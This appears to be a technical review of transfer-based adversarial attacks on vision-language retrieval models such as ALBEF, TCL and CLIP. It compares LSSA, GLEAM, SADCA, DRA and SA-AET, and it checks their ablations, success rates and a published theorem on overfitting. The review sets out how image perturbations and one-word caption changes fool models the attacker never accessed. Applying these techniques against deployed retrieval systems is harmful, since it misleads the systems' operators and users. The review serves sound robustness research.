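Suppose a photograph captioned "dog left of a chair" is cut into four blocks, with a window and a bare wall at the top and the dog and the chair below them. For simplicity, each block has a single brightness value. The table shows the photograph after a shuffle of all four blocks, and after a blend of 80% of the photograph with 20% of another, whose blocks have the values 100, 220, 180 and 40 from top left to bottom right.

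| Position | Original | After shuffle | After blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Window, 240 | Wall, 200 | Window, 212 |
| Top right | Wall, 200 | Window, 240 | Wall, 204 |
| Bottom left | Dog, 60 | Chair, 120 | Dog, 84 |
| Bottom right | Chair, 120 | Dog, 60 | Chair, 104 |

The shuffle moves the dog to the right of the chair without reducing the contrast of either object. The words "dog" and "chair" still describe the image, but "left of" does not. The blend keeps the dog on the left, but it reduces the difference in brightness between the dog and the chair from 60 levels to 20 and adds a faint second scene over both.

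A milder shuffle could rearrange only the pieces within the dog's block. That would scramble the dog, but any part that remained recognisable would still be to the left of the chair.

### Local shuffling in LSSA

Liu, Zhou and He (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, use this milder shuffle. They took the idea from adversarial training, which makes models more robust by training them on adversarial images. Their Local Shuffle and Sample-based Attack (LSSA) makes the adversarial image first and the caption second. Each of the ten steps on the image goes as follows:

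1. Pick one quarter of the current adversarial image at random, half as high and half as wide as the whole.
2. Cut that quarter into four equal pieces and put them back in random order.
3. Do this 20 times to get 20 shuffled copies, and resize images as SGA does.
4. Compute the gradient on each copy using the original caption, scale the gradients to the same size and average them.
5. Add the average to the running total from earlier steps, and move the current image by the sign of the total.

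With xₖ as the k-th shuffled copy, the running total is

gᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ + (1/20) Σₖ ∇J(xₖ, t) / ‖∇J(xₖ, t)‖

Scaling the gradients gives every copy an equal say, unlike in SGA.

The running total is ordinary momentum. Suppose the averaged gradients for one colour value are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4 over the first three steps. The total after the third step is +0.1, so the value still goes up, although the latest gradient alone would have lowered it.

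No other photograph enters the copies. Three quarters of each copy match the current image exactly, so most of the layout survives.

The "sample-based" part of the name refers only to the caption attack. Once the image is finished, LSSA draws 20 random points v₁ to v₂₀ close to it and chooses the one-word change that maximises

0.5 · J(v, t′) + 0.5 · (1/20) Σₖ J(vₖ, t′)

The clean image v gets half the weight, close to the 0.6 that DRA uses. The image attack itself takes no gradients at sampled points.

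The number of sampled points has little effect on the attack success rate. With ALBEF as the source, the rate on TCL is 59.33% with either one point or thirty. On the transformer version of CLIP, it rises only from 35.83% to 36.32%. With no points, the rate on TCL is 56.16%, but that setting also seems to leave the clean image out of the caption loss. The clean image may therefore account for most of the gain from sampling.

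### Shuffling a quarter or the whole image

Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval depends on where things are in a picture, so a transformation should add variety without destroying the layout. They tested this by comparing local shuffling with shuffling the whole image. The table gives text-retrieval success at R@1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the source and a budget of 2/255.

| Image transformation | ALBEF (source) | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
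|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA only | 97.24 | 44.68 | 33.25 | 35.38 |
| Whole-image shuffle | 91.97 | 48.26 | 34.87 | 38.85 |
| Local shuffle | 96.45 | 56.16 | 35.95 | 40.38 |

On TCL, local shuffling beats the whole-image version by 8 points. On the two versions of CLIP, it leads by only 1.1 and 1.5 points, so keeping the layout seems to matter much less for those targets.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because a whole-image shuffle destroys more of the layout and disturbs four times as much of the picture. A local shuffle might perform better simply because it alters less of the image.

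### LSSA against SGA and DRA

At a budget of 2/255, LSSA beats SGA for all twelve pairs of different models on Flickr30K text retrieval, by 5.2 points on average. Its largest gain is from ALBEF to TCL, where the rate rises from 44.68% to 59.43%. On MSCOCO the average gain is 5.4 points. Both attacks score 34.81% on MSCOCO from the convolutional CLIP to TCL, which may be a copying error.

Liu and colleagues don't compare LSSA with DRA, but the DRA paper reports results for the same budget and similar SGA baselines. In transfers from ALBEF, DRA reaches 49.74% on TCL, almost 10 points below LSSA. DRA scores higher on CLIP, with 39.14% against LSSA's 36.32% on the transformer version and 41.38% against 40.87% on the convolutional version.

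The direct comparison comes from the supplement to *Transform to Transfer* (2026), a paper that introduces a newer attack and tests LSSA at 8/255. Its LSSA figures are all within 1.7 points of those Liu and colleagues report for that budget. The table gives text-retrieval success at R@1 on Flickr30K.

| Source → target | DRA | LSSA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 91.57 | 96.21 | 4.64 |
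| ALBEF → CLIP, transformer | 46.26 | 53.25 | 6.99 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, convolutional | 49.55 | 56.45 | 6.90 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 95.20 | 98.75 | 3.55 |
| TCL → CLIP, transformer | 47.24 | 52.88 | 5.64 |
| TCL → CLIP, convolutional | 52.23 | 56.83 | 4.60 |
| CLIP, transformer → ALBEF | 27.81 | 45.99 | 18.18 |
| CLIP, transformer → TCL | 27.82 | 45.10 | 17.28 |
| CLIP, transformer → CLIP, convolutional | 64.88 | 78.54 | 13.66 |
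| CLIP, convolutional → ALBEF | 19.50 | 31.39 | 11.89 |
| CLIP, convolutional → TCL | 21.60 | 35.41 | 13.81 |
| CLIP, convolutional → CLIP, transformer | 48.47 | 65.28 | 16.81 |

LSSA scores higher in every comparison, with an average lead of 15.3 points when the source model is a version of CLIP and 5.4 points when it is ALBEF or TCL. It also scores higher in every text-retrieval comparison on MSCOCO. Compared with SA-AET's published scores, LSSA is up to 3.3 points behind when the source is ALBEF or TCL and 6 to 11 points ahead when it is CLIP.

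LSSA also keeps its lead over DRA beyond the top-ranked result. When attacks are transferred from ALBEF to CLIP's transformer, LSSA beats DRA by 7.0 points at R@1 and 8.6 points at R@10, whereas DRA's lead over SGA shrank from R@1 to R@10.

### How much of LSSA's gain is due to shuffling

LSSA differs from SGA in more than the shuffle. The next table shows the results of adding LSSA's parts one at a time, for attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL at 2/255.

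| Attack | Text retrieval, R@1 | Text retrieval, R@10 |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 44.68 | 16.13 |
| SGA without its first caption stage | 45.42 | 15.53 |
| With the sampled caption attack | 48.16 | 18.84 |
| With local shuffling | 52.79 | 23.85 |
| With both | 56.16 | 26.25 |
| With both and momentum (full LSSA) | 59.43 | 26.45 |

Shuffling adds 7 to 8 points at R@1, about half of the total gain, and a similar amount at R@10. Momentum adds 3.3 points at R@1 but almost nothing at R@10.

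The table also suggests that the earlier comparison overstates the effect of local shuffling. Local shuffling scored 56.16% on TCL there without the sampled caption attack, but only 52.79% here. The higher figure probably includes momentum.

Shuffling helps much less on CLIP than on TCL. Liu and colleagues compared the full attack, which uses 20 shuffled copies, with a version that uses none. Shuffling raised the attack's success rate on text retrieval by 4.69 points on TCL, 1.33 on the transformer-based CLIP and 0.72 on the convolutional CLIP. The two CLIP gains are about as large as the run-to-run variation in SGA.

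All these tests use the small budget. At 8/255, LSSA's average lead over SGA grows to 16.8 points. There is no ablation at that budget, so LSSA's large gains from CLIP could come from the shuffle, from momentum or from both.

### Bending the image in GLEAM

Liu, Ouyang and Cui (2025), a different group from the one behind LSSA, argue in *GLEAM* that earlier attacks either augment the data too little or disrupt its global meaning. Resizing may have the first problem and shuffling the second. Their Global-Local Enhanced Adversarial Multimodal attack combines a local and a global transformation of the image.

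The local transformation lays a 30 × 30 grid of control points over the image and moves the points. It uses NURBS (non-uniform rational B-splines), a method for describing smooth surfaces, so the picture bends around each moved point without tearing. The global transformation scales the image by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.8. Neither transformation adds another photograph. In the example above, the dog might look slightly stretched, but it would stay to the left of the chair.

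GLEAM also uses momentum. It stores the adversarial image from every step, not just the last two as in DRA, and uses these images to choose the changed word.

The supplement to *GLEAM* tests how much bending works best, using images made on ALBEF and text retrieval on CLIP's transformer. One test varies the number of control points, and the other varies how far they can move.

| Control points (displacement 10) | Success rate | Displacement (30 × 30 points) | Success rate |
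|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 79.65 | 5 | 84.12 |
| 20 × 20 | 83.64 | 10 | 86.66 |
| 30 × 30 | 86.66 | 15 | 86.12 |
| 40 × 40 | 85.32 | 20 | 81.25 |

Both too little and too much bending reduce transfer, which is consistent with the criticism that earlier methods based on resizing are too weak and those based on shuffling destroy too much. But the tests compare only versions of GLEAM, so they don't show that this criticism is correct.

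The differences are also small compared with GLEAM's overall success. Even the worst setting, at 79.65%, is far above DRA's 46.26% for the same pair of models at 8/255. The exact amount of bending can't explain a gap that large, though differences in attack settings could explain part of it.

GLEAM's abstract claims success rates in retrieval more than 10 to 30% higher than earlier attacks. These margins are for the whole attack, including its new caption method and momentum.

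### Learned transformations

LSSA and GLEAM always apply the same kind of transformation. *Transform to Transfer* argues that such fixed choices limit transfer, and its attack learns which combination of transformations to use. Papernotes' online summary of the paper describes these as transformations of blocks of the image and mentions no blending with other photographs. How much of the layout survives depends on the combination used.

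The attack also uses a form of integrated gradients. The original technique averages gradients taken at points along a path from a reference image to the image itself. This version samples gradients along several paths of transformed images. PAM and DRA also take gradients at intermediate points, but those points lie between successive adversarial images.

Its success rates at 8/255 and ten steps are much higher than LSSA's. When attacks transfer from ALBEF on Flickr30K, text-retrieval success at R@1 is 92.27% on the transformer CLIP and 93.36% on the convolutional CLIP, compared with 46.26% and 49.55% for DRA. At R@10, success on the transformer CLIP is still 78.66%, compared with 17.17% for DRA and 25.81% for LSSA. Across the twelve pairs, it beats DRA by an average of 35 points at R@1.

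The convolutional CLIP is again the weakest source, reaching 55.16% on ALBEF and 57.74% on TCL. These comparisons use complete attacks, so they can't separate the effect of the learned transformations from that of the gradients sampled along paths.

### Crops in MAA and SADCA

MAA shows the effect of a transformation more clearly. Zhang and colleagues use its sliding crops to make the perturbation rely less on features and regions that only the source model uses. Each crop preserves the layout within it but may cut out part of the scene. In the earlier ablation, which kept the loss fixed, attacks using these crops transferred better than those using DIM and far better than those without augmentation.

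The SADCA attack in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses crops. At each step, it takes ten random crops of the current adversarial image, each covering 40% to 80% of the image's area, and enlarges them to full size.

The attack then applies a random operation to each copy, such as a rotation, a flip or a change of brightness. A left-right flip would put the dog on the wrong side of the chair, so SADCA doesn't always preserve the layout.

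The new loss pushes the image away from its correct captions and towards 20 randomly chosen captions of other images, each with a weight of 0.2. SADCA brings in content from other images only through this loss, whereas ScMix mixes another photograph into the pixels. SADCA alternates five times between changing the caption and taking ten steps on the image, for a total of 50 image steps.

SADCA also joins pairs of adversarial captions into longer ones while it perturbs the image. Li and colleagues treat the crops and the joined captions as a single augmentation module.

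### The same loss with different transformations

To test this module, Li and colleagues kept SADCA's loss and replaced the module with DIM and with two other transformations from image classification, SIA and BSR. SIA (structure invariant attack) divides the image into blocks and transforms each one at random without moving it. *Learning to Transform* (2024) describes BSR as splitting the image into blocks and then shuffling and rotating them, and uses a 2 × 2 grid.

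The following table shows the published text-retrieval rates for each source, averaged over the three target models. The figures are for Flickr30K at R@1 and a budget of 8/255.

| Transformation | From ALBEF | From TCL | From CLIP, transformer | From CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 80.9 | 84.5 | 59.6 | 36.7 |
| SIA | 81.1 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 55.6 |
| BSR | 84.9 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 50.2 |
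| SADCA's own module | 88.4 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 60.7 |

With CLIP as the source, transforming blocks clearly beats plain input diversity. SIA outperforms DIM by about 25 points with the transformer version and 19 with the convolutional one. With ALBEF or TCL as the source, SIA does about as well as DIM, and BSR is about 4 points better.

BSR's results weaken the case that an attack must preserve the image's layout. BSR moves every block, yet it outperforms SIA from three of the four source models and succeeds on 100% of queries on the source model in every case. The whole-image shuffle tested with LSSA lowered success on the source model, but that test used a quarter of BSR's budget and a fifth as many steps. A larger budget and more steps may make up for the damage to the layout.

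SADCA's own module performs best with three source models and slightly worse than BSR when the source is TCL. Replacing the module also removes the joined captions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image transformations.

### SADCA's lead over SA-AET

Averaged over all twelve pairs, SADCA succeeds on 82.0% of text-retrieval queries and SA-AET on 56.4%. But SA-AET takes only ten steps in that comparison and doesn't transform blocks. Li and colleagues also ran SA-AET with 50 steps and SIA, which raised its average to 76.3% and reduced SADCA's lead from 25.6 points to 5.7.

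The remaining lead seems to come from the augmentation module. SADCA's loss combined with SIA averages 76.3%, the same as SA-AET at the same number of steps. SGA with SIA and 50 steps reaches 59.2%, so both methods add about 17 points to this simpler attack. This suggests that SADCA's new loss and repeated caption changes help about as much as SA-AET's sampling and projection.

### Block transformations and trajectory sampling together

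Li and colleagues also added SIA to SGA and SA-AET without increasing the number of steps, so the effect of the transformation is easier to see. The table again shows text-retrieval success averaged over the three targets, at ten steps and 8/255.

| Attack | From ALBEF | From TCL | From CLIP, transformer | From CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 54.7 | 57.0 | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| SGA with SIA | 65.1 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 29.5 |
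| DRA | 62.5 | 64.9 | 40.2 | 29.9 |
| SA-AET | 69.7 | 71.6 | 48.9 | 35.1 |
| SA-AET with SIA | 75.3 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 38.5 |

SIA adds 13 points to SGA on average. SGA with SIA then beats DRA on ten of the twelve pairs, although SIA was designed for image classifiers and SGA takes no samples from the triangle. In both exceptions, the source model is the convolutional CLIP.

SIA adds less to SA-AET, about 8 points on average, so the two kinds of variation overlap somewhat. Neither replaces the other, though, since SA-AET with SIA also beats SGA with SIA by about 9 points.

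The exceptions are transfers between ALBEF and TCL, where adding SIA lowers SA-AET's success rate by 1 to 2 points in each direction. The ALBEF-to-TCL figure is uncertain because the paper lists the same three rates for text and image retrieval, and one set is probably a copy of the other. SA-AET already succeeds on more than 96% of queries for these pairs, so SIA could not have raised the rate much.

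## Does sampling near the clean image prevent overfitting?

Gao and colleagues explain DRA's gains by saying that it reduces overfitting, or reliance on details that only the source model has. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attack that keeps optimising on one source model overfits that model.
2. SGA makes all its resized copies from the current adversarial image, so they have the same problem.
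3. The source model played no part in making the clean image.
4. Gradients taken nearer to the clean image should therefore overfit less and transfer better.

### Testing each step

The evidence of overfitting is that the images SGA generates using ALBEF almost always fool ALBEF but usually fail to fool CLIP's transformer. This gap could also arise without overfitting if the two models respond to different patterns.

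A stricter test is whether further optimisation makes transfer worse. It can for image classifiers. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, cite an earlier finding that multi-step attacks transfer less well than single-step ones. In Li and colleagues' results for vision-language models, transfer improved with more steps. With block transformations added, going from 10 steps to 50 raised average success on other models by about 4 points for SGA and about 12 for SA-AET. We would expect SGA to gain less if SA-AET's triangle sampling limits overfitting. The block transformations may also limit overfitting, so SGA could behave differently without them.

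The second step also applies to DRA, because the samples it selects are mostly the current adversarial image. DRA can weaken the dependence on the source model but not remove it.

The source model computes the gradient at the clean image, so that gradient depends on the model even though the image's pixels do not. SGA's copies also already contain random noise, which is independent of the source model. If independence were enough to prevent overfitting, this noise should have prevented it.

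Sampling closer to the clean image can't help indefinitely. If every gradient came from the clean image, all ten steps would be the same apart from the noise, and the attack would amount to a single step at the full budget. The overfitting argument doesn't explain why sampling should stop short of that point.

### Information stored in weights

To support their argument, Gao and colleagues feed 1,000 adversarial examples to four vision-language models, estimate the "information in weights" (IIW) and average the results at each stage of the attack. They take a lower IIW to mean less risk of overfitting. Under SGA, the estimate falls at first and then rises sharply, while under DRA it stays low throughout.

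The measure comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, who use it to study how neural networks learn. It is the mutual information I(w; S) between a network's weights w and its training set S, or roughly how much the weights reveal about the examples they were trained on. An existing theorem uses it to limit the average gap between a network's error on new data and on its training data:

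average gap ≤ √( 2σ² · I(w; S) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and σ limits how widely the loss can vary. Computing I(w; S) exactly is impractical, so Wang, Huang and colleagues estimate it as

Ĩ = (n / T) · Σ (Δθ · ∇ℓₖ)²

where Δθ is how far training moved the weights and ∇ℓₖ is the gradient of the loss on the k-th of T batches, taken with respect to the weights. Suppose a network has two weights, which training moved by 0.2 and −0.1, and two batches have the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 4). The products are 0.5 and −0.2, and their squares average 0.145. With 100 training examples, the estimate is 14.5.

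An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels and leaves the model's weights fixed. Gao and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the measure to a single image. If they used the adversarial image in place of a training batch, the result would show how sensitive the model's loss on that image is to a change in the weights, which is different from how much the image depends on the source model.

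An attack fits a perturbation to the source model, as training fits weights to data. A closer equivalent of IIW would therefore measure how much information the perturbation contains about the source model.

Even with a suitable measure, this comparison couldn't show that sampling causes the better transfer, because it covers only two attacks, and the one that transfers better has the lower value. Transfer rates differ across the six parts of the triangle, so measuring all six would show whether the value is at least correlated with the transfer rate.

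### Interactions between parts of a perturbation

Jia and colleagues instead offer a mathematical argument, which relies on the finding by Wang, Ren and colleagues that perturbations transfer better when their parts interact less.

An interaction is the extra effect that two parts of a perturbation have together. Suppose changing one region of an image raises the attack's score by 1, changing another raises it by 2, and changing both raises it by 5. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. With more than two regions, the calculation uses Shapley values, which average each region's contribution over all combinations of the others.

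Wang, Ren and colleagues made perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets and tested those from each family on the other. Perturbations with lower average interaction did more damage to the target model. Because interactions depend on perturbation size, they kept the overall size about the same to make the comparison fair.

They also tested the link directly by adding a penalty for interactions to the attack. With DenseNet-201 as the source, this raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 37.6% to 63.0%. Most other rates rose too, although a few that were already above 90% fell by several points. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows what happens when an attacker deliberately reduces the interactions.

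All of these tests used image classifiers. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) later derived the same link, but only under two assumptions about transferability. Jia and colleagues apply the finding to retrieval models without measuring the interactions in those models.

### The theorem for the evolution triangle

The theorem describes a simplified attack. As before, γ is the weight on the previous adversarial image and η is the weight on the current one (the preprint uses other letters). Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss at image x, and δₜ the perturbation after t steps. Then

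δₜ = δₜ₋₁ + g( v + γ · δₜ₋₂ + η · δₜ₋₁ )

Setting γ = 0 and η = 1 gives the theorem's version of SGA. Several parts of the real attacks are missing:

- the sign function
- clipping
- resizing and random noise, so "SGA" here is just ordinary gradient ascent
- the random choice of weights at each step and the selection of the most damaging sample

The proof approximates each gradient using the gradient g at the clean image and the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes nearby. The perturbation becomes a multiple of g plus a multiple of Hg. The average interaction then depends on two curvature terms, which the preprint calls A and B. They appear below as X and Y, because A and B already name sub-triangles:

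X = average over pairs i, j of gᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · gⱼ

Y = average over pairs i, j of gᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · (Hg)ⱼ

For SGA, the average interaction after t steps is

t³Y + t²(X − Y)

For the triangle, the theorem as printed gives

(γ + η)Yt³ + (X − 2γY)t² + (2X − (γ + η)Y)t + X + 2γY

Jia and colleagues conclude that the second expression is smaller because γ + η is less than 1.

### Checking the algebra

The two formulas should agree when γ = 0 and η = 1, since the attacks are then identical. But the printed triangle formula gives t³Y + t²X + t(2X − Y) + X, which is not the formula for SGA. The extra terms appear to come from using t + 1 steps in one part of the calculation and t in another.

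The proof in the supplement ends with a different formula:

t²X + [ t(t − 1)(t − 2)γ + t²(t − 1)η ]Y

This one does reduce to SGA's. The table compares all three at a point in sub-triangle A, with weights of 0.3 on the previous image and 0.1 on the current one.

| Step | SGA | Triangle, from the proof | Triangle, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4X + 4Y | 4X + 0.4Y | 9X + 0.6Y |
| 10 | 100X + 900Y | 100X + 306Y | 121X + 336.6Y |

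Under the printed formula, the triangle has the lower interaction at step 2 only if X is below 0.68Y, and at step 10 only if X is below about 26.8Y. A sum of weights below 1 is therefore not enough to prove the claim.

The proof's formula supports the claim better. Subtracting it from SGA's leaves

t(t − 1) · [ t(1 − γ − η) + 2γ ] · Y

X cancels out, so the triangle has lower interaction from step 2 onwards whenever Y is positive. Y is likely to be positive because, averaged over all pairs, it equals the squared length of Hg divided by the square of the number of colour values, which can't be negative. Excluding each value's pairing with itself could in principle make Y negative, but it removes only a tiny share of the pairs.

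So the inequality probably holds for the simplified attack, but the size of the difference is unknown because Jia and colleagues report neither X nor Y. The interaction at step 10 is 31% lower than SGA's if X is 10 times Y, but only 5% lower if X is 100 times Y.

The theorem also doesn't hold the perturbation's size fixed, which Wang, Ren and colleagues considered necessary for a fair comparison. When X is positive, SGA's perturbation in the theorem is the larger of the two, so some of its extra interaction may come from size alone. In the real attacks, the sign function and clipping would remove much of the difference in size, and the theorem doesn't show how much of the gap in interaction would remain.

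### The loss ratio

Jia and colleagues also report a measure called alpha, taken from earlier research on transfer between models. For each target model, it divides the loss from an adversarial pair made on the source model by the loss from a pair made on the target itself:

alpha = J(transferred image and caption) / J(image and caption made on the target)

An alpha of 1 would mean that the transferred attack does as much damage as one with full access to the target. Jia and colleagues average alpha over Flickr30K for each of the twelve pairs of different models, and SA-AET has the highest average for every pair. DRA outperforms SGA by a fairly small margin, while SA-AET outperforms both by a wide margin.

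This ratio can be misleading when J is the negative similarity. If the transferred attack leaves a similarity of −0.1 and the target's own attack leaves −0.4, the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, and alpha is 0.25. If the similarities are 0.20 and 0.05 instead, alpha is −0.20 / −0.05 = 4, although the transferred attack is still weaker. The measure works only if the target's own attack usually pushes the similarity below zero, or if the loss has another form that stays positive. The published values rise with the success rate, so one of these conditions probably holds.

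Even then, alpha mostly measures transfer again on a finer scale. It can show how much damage the attack does beyond changing the top result, but not what causes that damage. The small gain from SGA to DRA fits the earlier finding that many of DRA's extra successes move the correct caption down only a few places. Alpha also includes the effect of the changed word, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling on the image.

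### Smaller perturbations as another explanation

Sampling near the clean image also weakens the perturbation. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on the two adversarial images, the perturbation keeps about 40% of its strength, and this weakening may be the only reason the sampling helps.

Sampling near the clean image could plausibly improve transfer. After a few steps, the source model no longer matches the image with its caption, but a target model may still do so. Weakening the perturbation puts the source model in a similar position. Its gradient is then a direction for breaking a match that still exists, which may be more useful against the target than a gradient computed after the source model has already been fooled.

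Comparing the six sub-triangles is not enough to distinguish this explanation from the theorem. The table uses weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in each possible order. The last column is based on an assumed change in a colour value of 4 levels in the previous adversarial image and 6 in the current one.

| Sampling region | Multiple of Y in the interaction, step 10 | Change left in the sample, levels |
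|---|---|---|
| Sub-triangle A | 306 | 1.8 |
| Sub-triangle F | 342 | 2.2 |
| Sub-triangle B | 522 | 3.0 |
| Sub-triangle E | 612 | 4.0 |
| Sub-triangle C | 702 | 4.2 |
| Sub-triangle D | 756 | 4.8 |
| Current image only (SGA) | 900 | 6.0 |

Both columns rank the sub-triangles in the same order. They correctly put A first, and even its lead over F could be partly due to size, because the previous perturbation is smaller while the attack is still building up. But they also put C ahead of D, although C transferred worst in the experiments. Neither explanation is complete, unless that result was due to chance.

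A simple control would show whether the previous image matters. Instead of sampling the triangle, the attack would scale down the current perturbation and take its gradient at

e = v + s · δᵢ

with s chosen so that each sample's perturbation is as large as in SA-AET. The resizing, selection rule, caption attack and number of gradients would stay the same. If this version transferred as well as SA-AET, the previous image would be unnecessary. If it did worse, the previous image would be adding something beyond a smaller perturbation. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues report such a run.

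Blending in the clean image only weakens the perturbation, so the control couldn't separate the effect of a weaker perturbation from that of being closer to the clean image. Calling the clean image "independent of the source model" therefore adds no extra prediction here.

A 2026 successor, *DDGA* (Dirichlet Distributional Gradient Aggregation), keeps the triangle but replaces random sampling, which it describes as unstable when the attack can draw only a few samples, with a learned probability distribution over the three weights. If the learned distribution gave the previous image almost no weight, that would suggest the simpler line of scaled perturbations is enough. This evidence would be indirect, because the weights that work best on the source model may not transfer best.

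## How much of the gain comes from the image, and at what cost

A fair test of whether a method beats plain input diversity would change only how the attack computes the image's gradient. Both attacks would compute the same number of gradients and use the same perturbation budget, caption attack, source model and test pairs. The comparison between DRA and SGA uses the same budget, source model and test pairs, but DRA also uses a different rule to choose which caption word to change and computes almost twice as many gradients.

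Results also vary between repeated runs. For SGA from ALBEF to TCL at 2/255, Gao and colleagues report a text-retrieval success rate of 45.42%, Liu and colleagues report 44.68%, and He and colleagues report 46.05%. Their figures for the convolutional CLIP range from 34.93% to 36.40%. A new method's lead of about one percentage point over another paper's SGA figure is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

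### What one changed word does in image retrieval

In image retrieval the caption is the query, so changing one word affects its match with every candidate image. The table shows R@1 success rates for attacks made on ALBEF and transferred to CLIP's transformer, with an image perturbation limit of 8/255. The MSCOCO column comes from Jia and colleagues, who corrected the figure for the word-only attack.

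| What the attack does | Flickr30K | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 15.82 | 27.06 |
| One word only | 43.17 | 52.28 |
| Both separately | 45.72 | 65.82 |
| SGA | 46.78 | 69.71 |
| DRA | 56.80 | 75.31 |
| SA-AET | 63.89 | 80.24 |

On Flickr30K, SGA scores 46.78%, while changing one word alone scores 43.17%, so the image perturbation and everything else in SGA add only 3.61 points.

Most of the queries that the PGD perturbation breaks also fail under the word change alone. If every query that fails under one change also fails under both, the overlap is 43.17 + 15.82 − 45.72 = 13.27 points, or 84% of PGD's successes. In these queries, the correct image probably scored only slightly higher than the others.

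The image matters more on MSCOCO, where adding a PGD attack on the image to the word change raises success by 13.5 points. SGA adds only another 3.9 points. So even there, most of the image's contribution comes from ordinary PGD, without resized copies.

### SGA's weak choice of word

SGA's caption attack seems to be weaker against CLIP than the word-only attack. Without resized copies, SGA examples crafted on ALBEF succeed on 39.88% of image-retrieval queries against CLIP's transformer, 3.3 points below changing the word alone. On the convolutional CLIP, SGA succeeds on 42.54% of queries and the word-only attack on 46.11%. An image perturbation is unlikely to help CLIP find the right match, so SGA's word change is the likely cause of the lower rates.

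SGA chooses that word using only the finished adversarial image, and CLIP may still give that image almost the same embedding as the clean one.

The same weakness could explain why SGA does slightly worse on MSCOCO than PGD with a separately chosen word when TCL is the source. This odd result holds for both versions of CLIP and both retrieval directions. In image retrieval on the convolutional CLIP, the success rates are 67.34% for SGA and 69.37% for the simpler attack.

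This makes SGA a poor baseline for measuring image methods on CLIP, because a new attack can beat it by choosing a better word without improving the image.

### Dividing DRA's gain

DRA puts a weight of 0.6 on the clean image when choosing the word, and SGA puts none. Gao and colleagues also tried a weight of 0.2, with the image attack unchanged. The next table uses their runs from ALBEF on Flickr30K in which the finished adversarial image has a weight of 0.2 and the previous adversarial image has the remaining weight. The last column gives the share of DRA's gain over SGA that comes from raising the clean image's weight from 0.2 to 0.6.

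| Target and task | SGA | DRA, weight 0.2 | DRA, weight 0.6 | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL, text retrieval | 87.88 | 90.41 | 91.57 | 31% |
| TCL, image retrieval | 88.05 | 90.43 | 91.17 | 24% |
| CLIP transformer, text retrieval | 36.69 | 41.96 | 46.26 | 45% |
| CLIP transformer, image retrieval | 46.78 | 51.87 | 56.80 | 49% |
| CLIP convolutional, text retrieval | 39.59 | 46.49 | 49.55 | 31% |
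| CLIP convolutional, image retrieval | 49.78 | 55.30 | 59.01 | 40% |

In text retrieval on CLIP's transformer, DRA fools the model on 78 more of the 815 images than SGA does. At least 35 of those 78 depend on the larger weight, which affects only the word.

The true share is probably higher, because the table leaves out the gain from the first 0.2 of weight. On this target, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 added 3.1 points, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 added 1.2. If the benefit shrinks steadily as the weight grows, the first 0.2 also added at least 3 points, which would leave only about 2 of the 9.6 points for sampling the triangle. This is an extrapolation, but it fits Gao and colleagues' results from removing each of the two changes in turn. Removing the image sampling weakened the attack more on TCL, while removing the new caption rule weakened it more on the two versions of CLIP.

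Image sampling matters most for transfer between ALBEF and TCL, where DRA's total gain is under four points. Most of the gain seems to come from the caption in the cases where it is close to ten points.

Liu and colleagues varied the clean image's weight in LSSA's caption attack from 0 to 1, again transferring attacks from ALBEF to TCL, and the attacks succeeded most often at 0.5. LSSA's image attack differs from DRA's, so the benefit of including the clean image in the caption attack isn't specific to DRA.

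### Better evidence from SA-AET

SA-AET gives a fairer test of the image attack because it uses the same caption weights and computes the same number of gradients as DRA. But its projection changes the loss, which could affect the choice of word. Restricting the samples to sub-triangle A changes neither the loss nor the weights.

That restriction added 6.5 points in text retrieval on CLIP's transformer and 5.4 in image retrieval. A little of this gain may still come from the caption, because the adversarial images have 40% of the weight in the choice of word. It is still the best evidence that sampling along the trajectory makes the image itself transfer better, and it suggests that the choice of where to sample matters more than sampling itself.

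The results for visual grounding are similar. Gao and colleagues made adversarial images on ALBEF and tested them on a version of ALBEF trained for grounding, apparently without changing the phrase to locate. On the RefCOCO+ validation set, accuracy fell from 58.46% to 50.56% with SGA and 49.70% with DRA. Jia and colleagues report 47.44% for SA-AET. DRA therefore lowers accuracy by 0.9 points more than SGA, and SA-AET lowers it by another 2.3. But the source and target models are so closely related that these results are weak evidence about transfer to CLIP.

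In the MAA paper's image-only tests of transfer between versions of CLIP, SGA succeeded about twice as often as PGD. But SGA's image alone succeeded on only about 15% of text-retrieval queries on ResNet-101, compared with 44% when SGA also changed a word. The combined rate alone therefore doesn't show how weak the image attack is.

### Gradients and running time

PGD computes one gradient per step, or ten in total. SGA computes five per step, one for each resized copy, for a total of 50. DRA also computes five gradients in its first step. Each of its other nine steps computes five for the trial samples and five for the resized copies of the chosen sample, so the total is 5 + 9 × 10 = 95. DRA also evaluates the loss 45 times to choose its samples.

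Gao and colleagues measured the average time per adversarial example. They don't state the units, which are probably seconds.

| Source model | SGA, image | DRA, image | SGA, total | DRA, total | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 1.66 | 4.27 | 2.02 | 4.60 | 2.28 |
| TCL | 1.64 | 4.21 | 1.99 | 4.53 | 2.28 |
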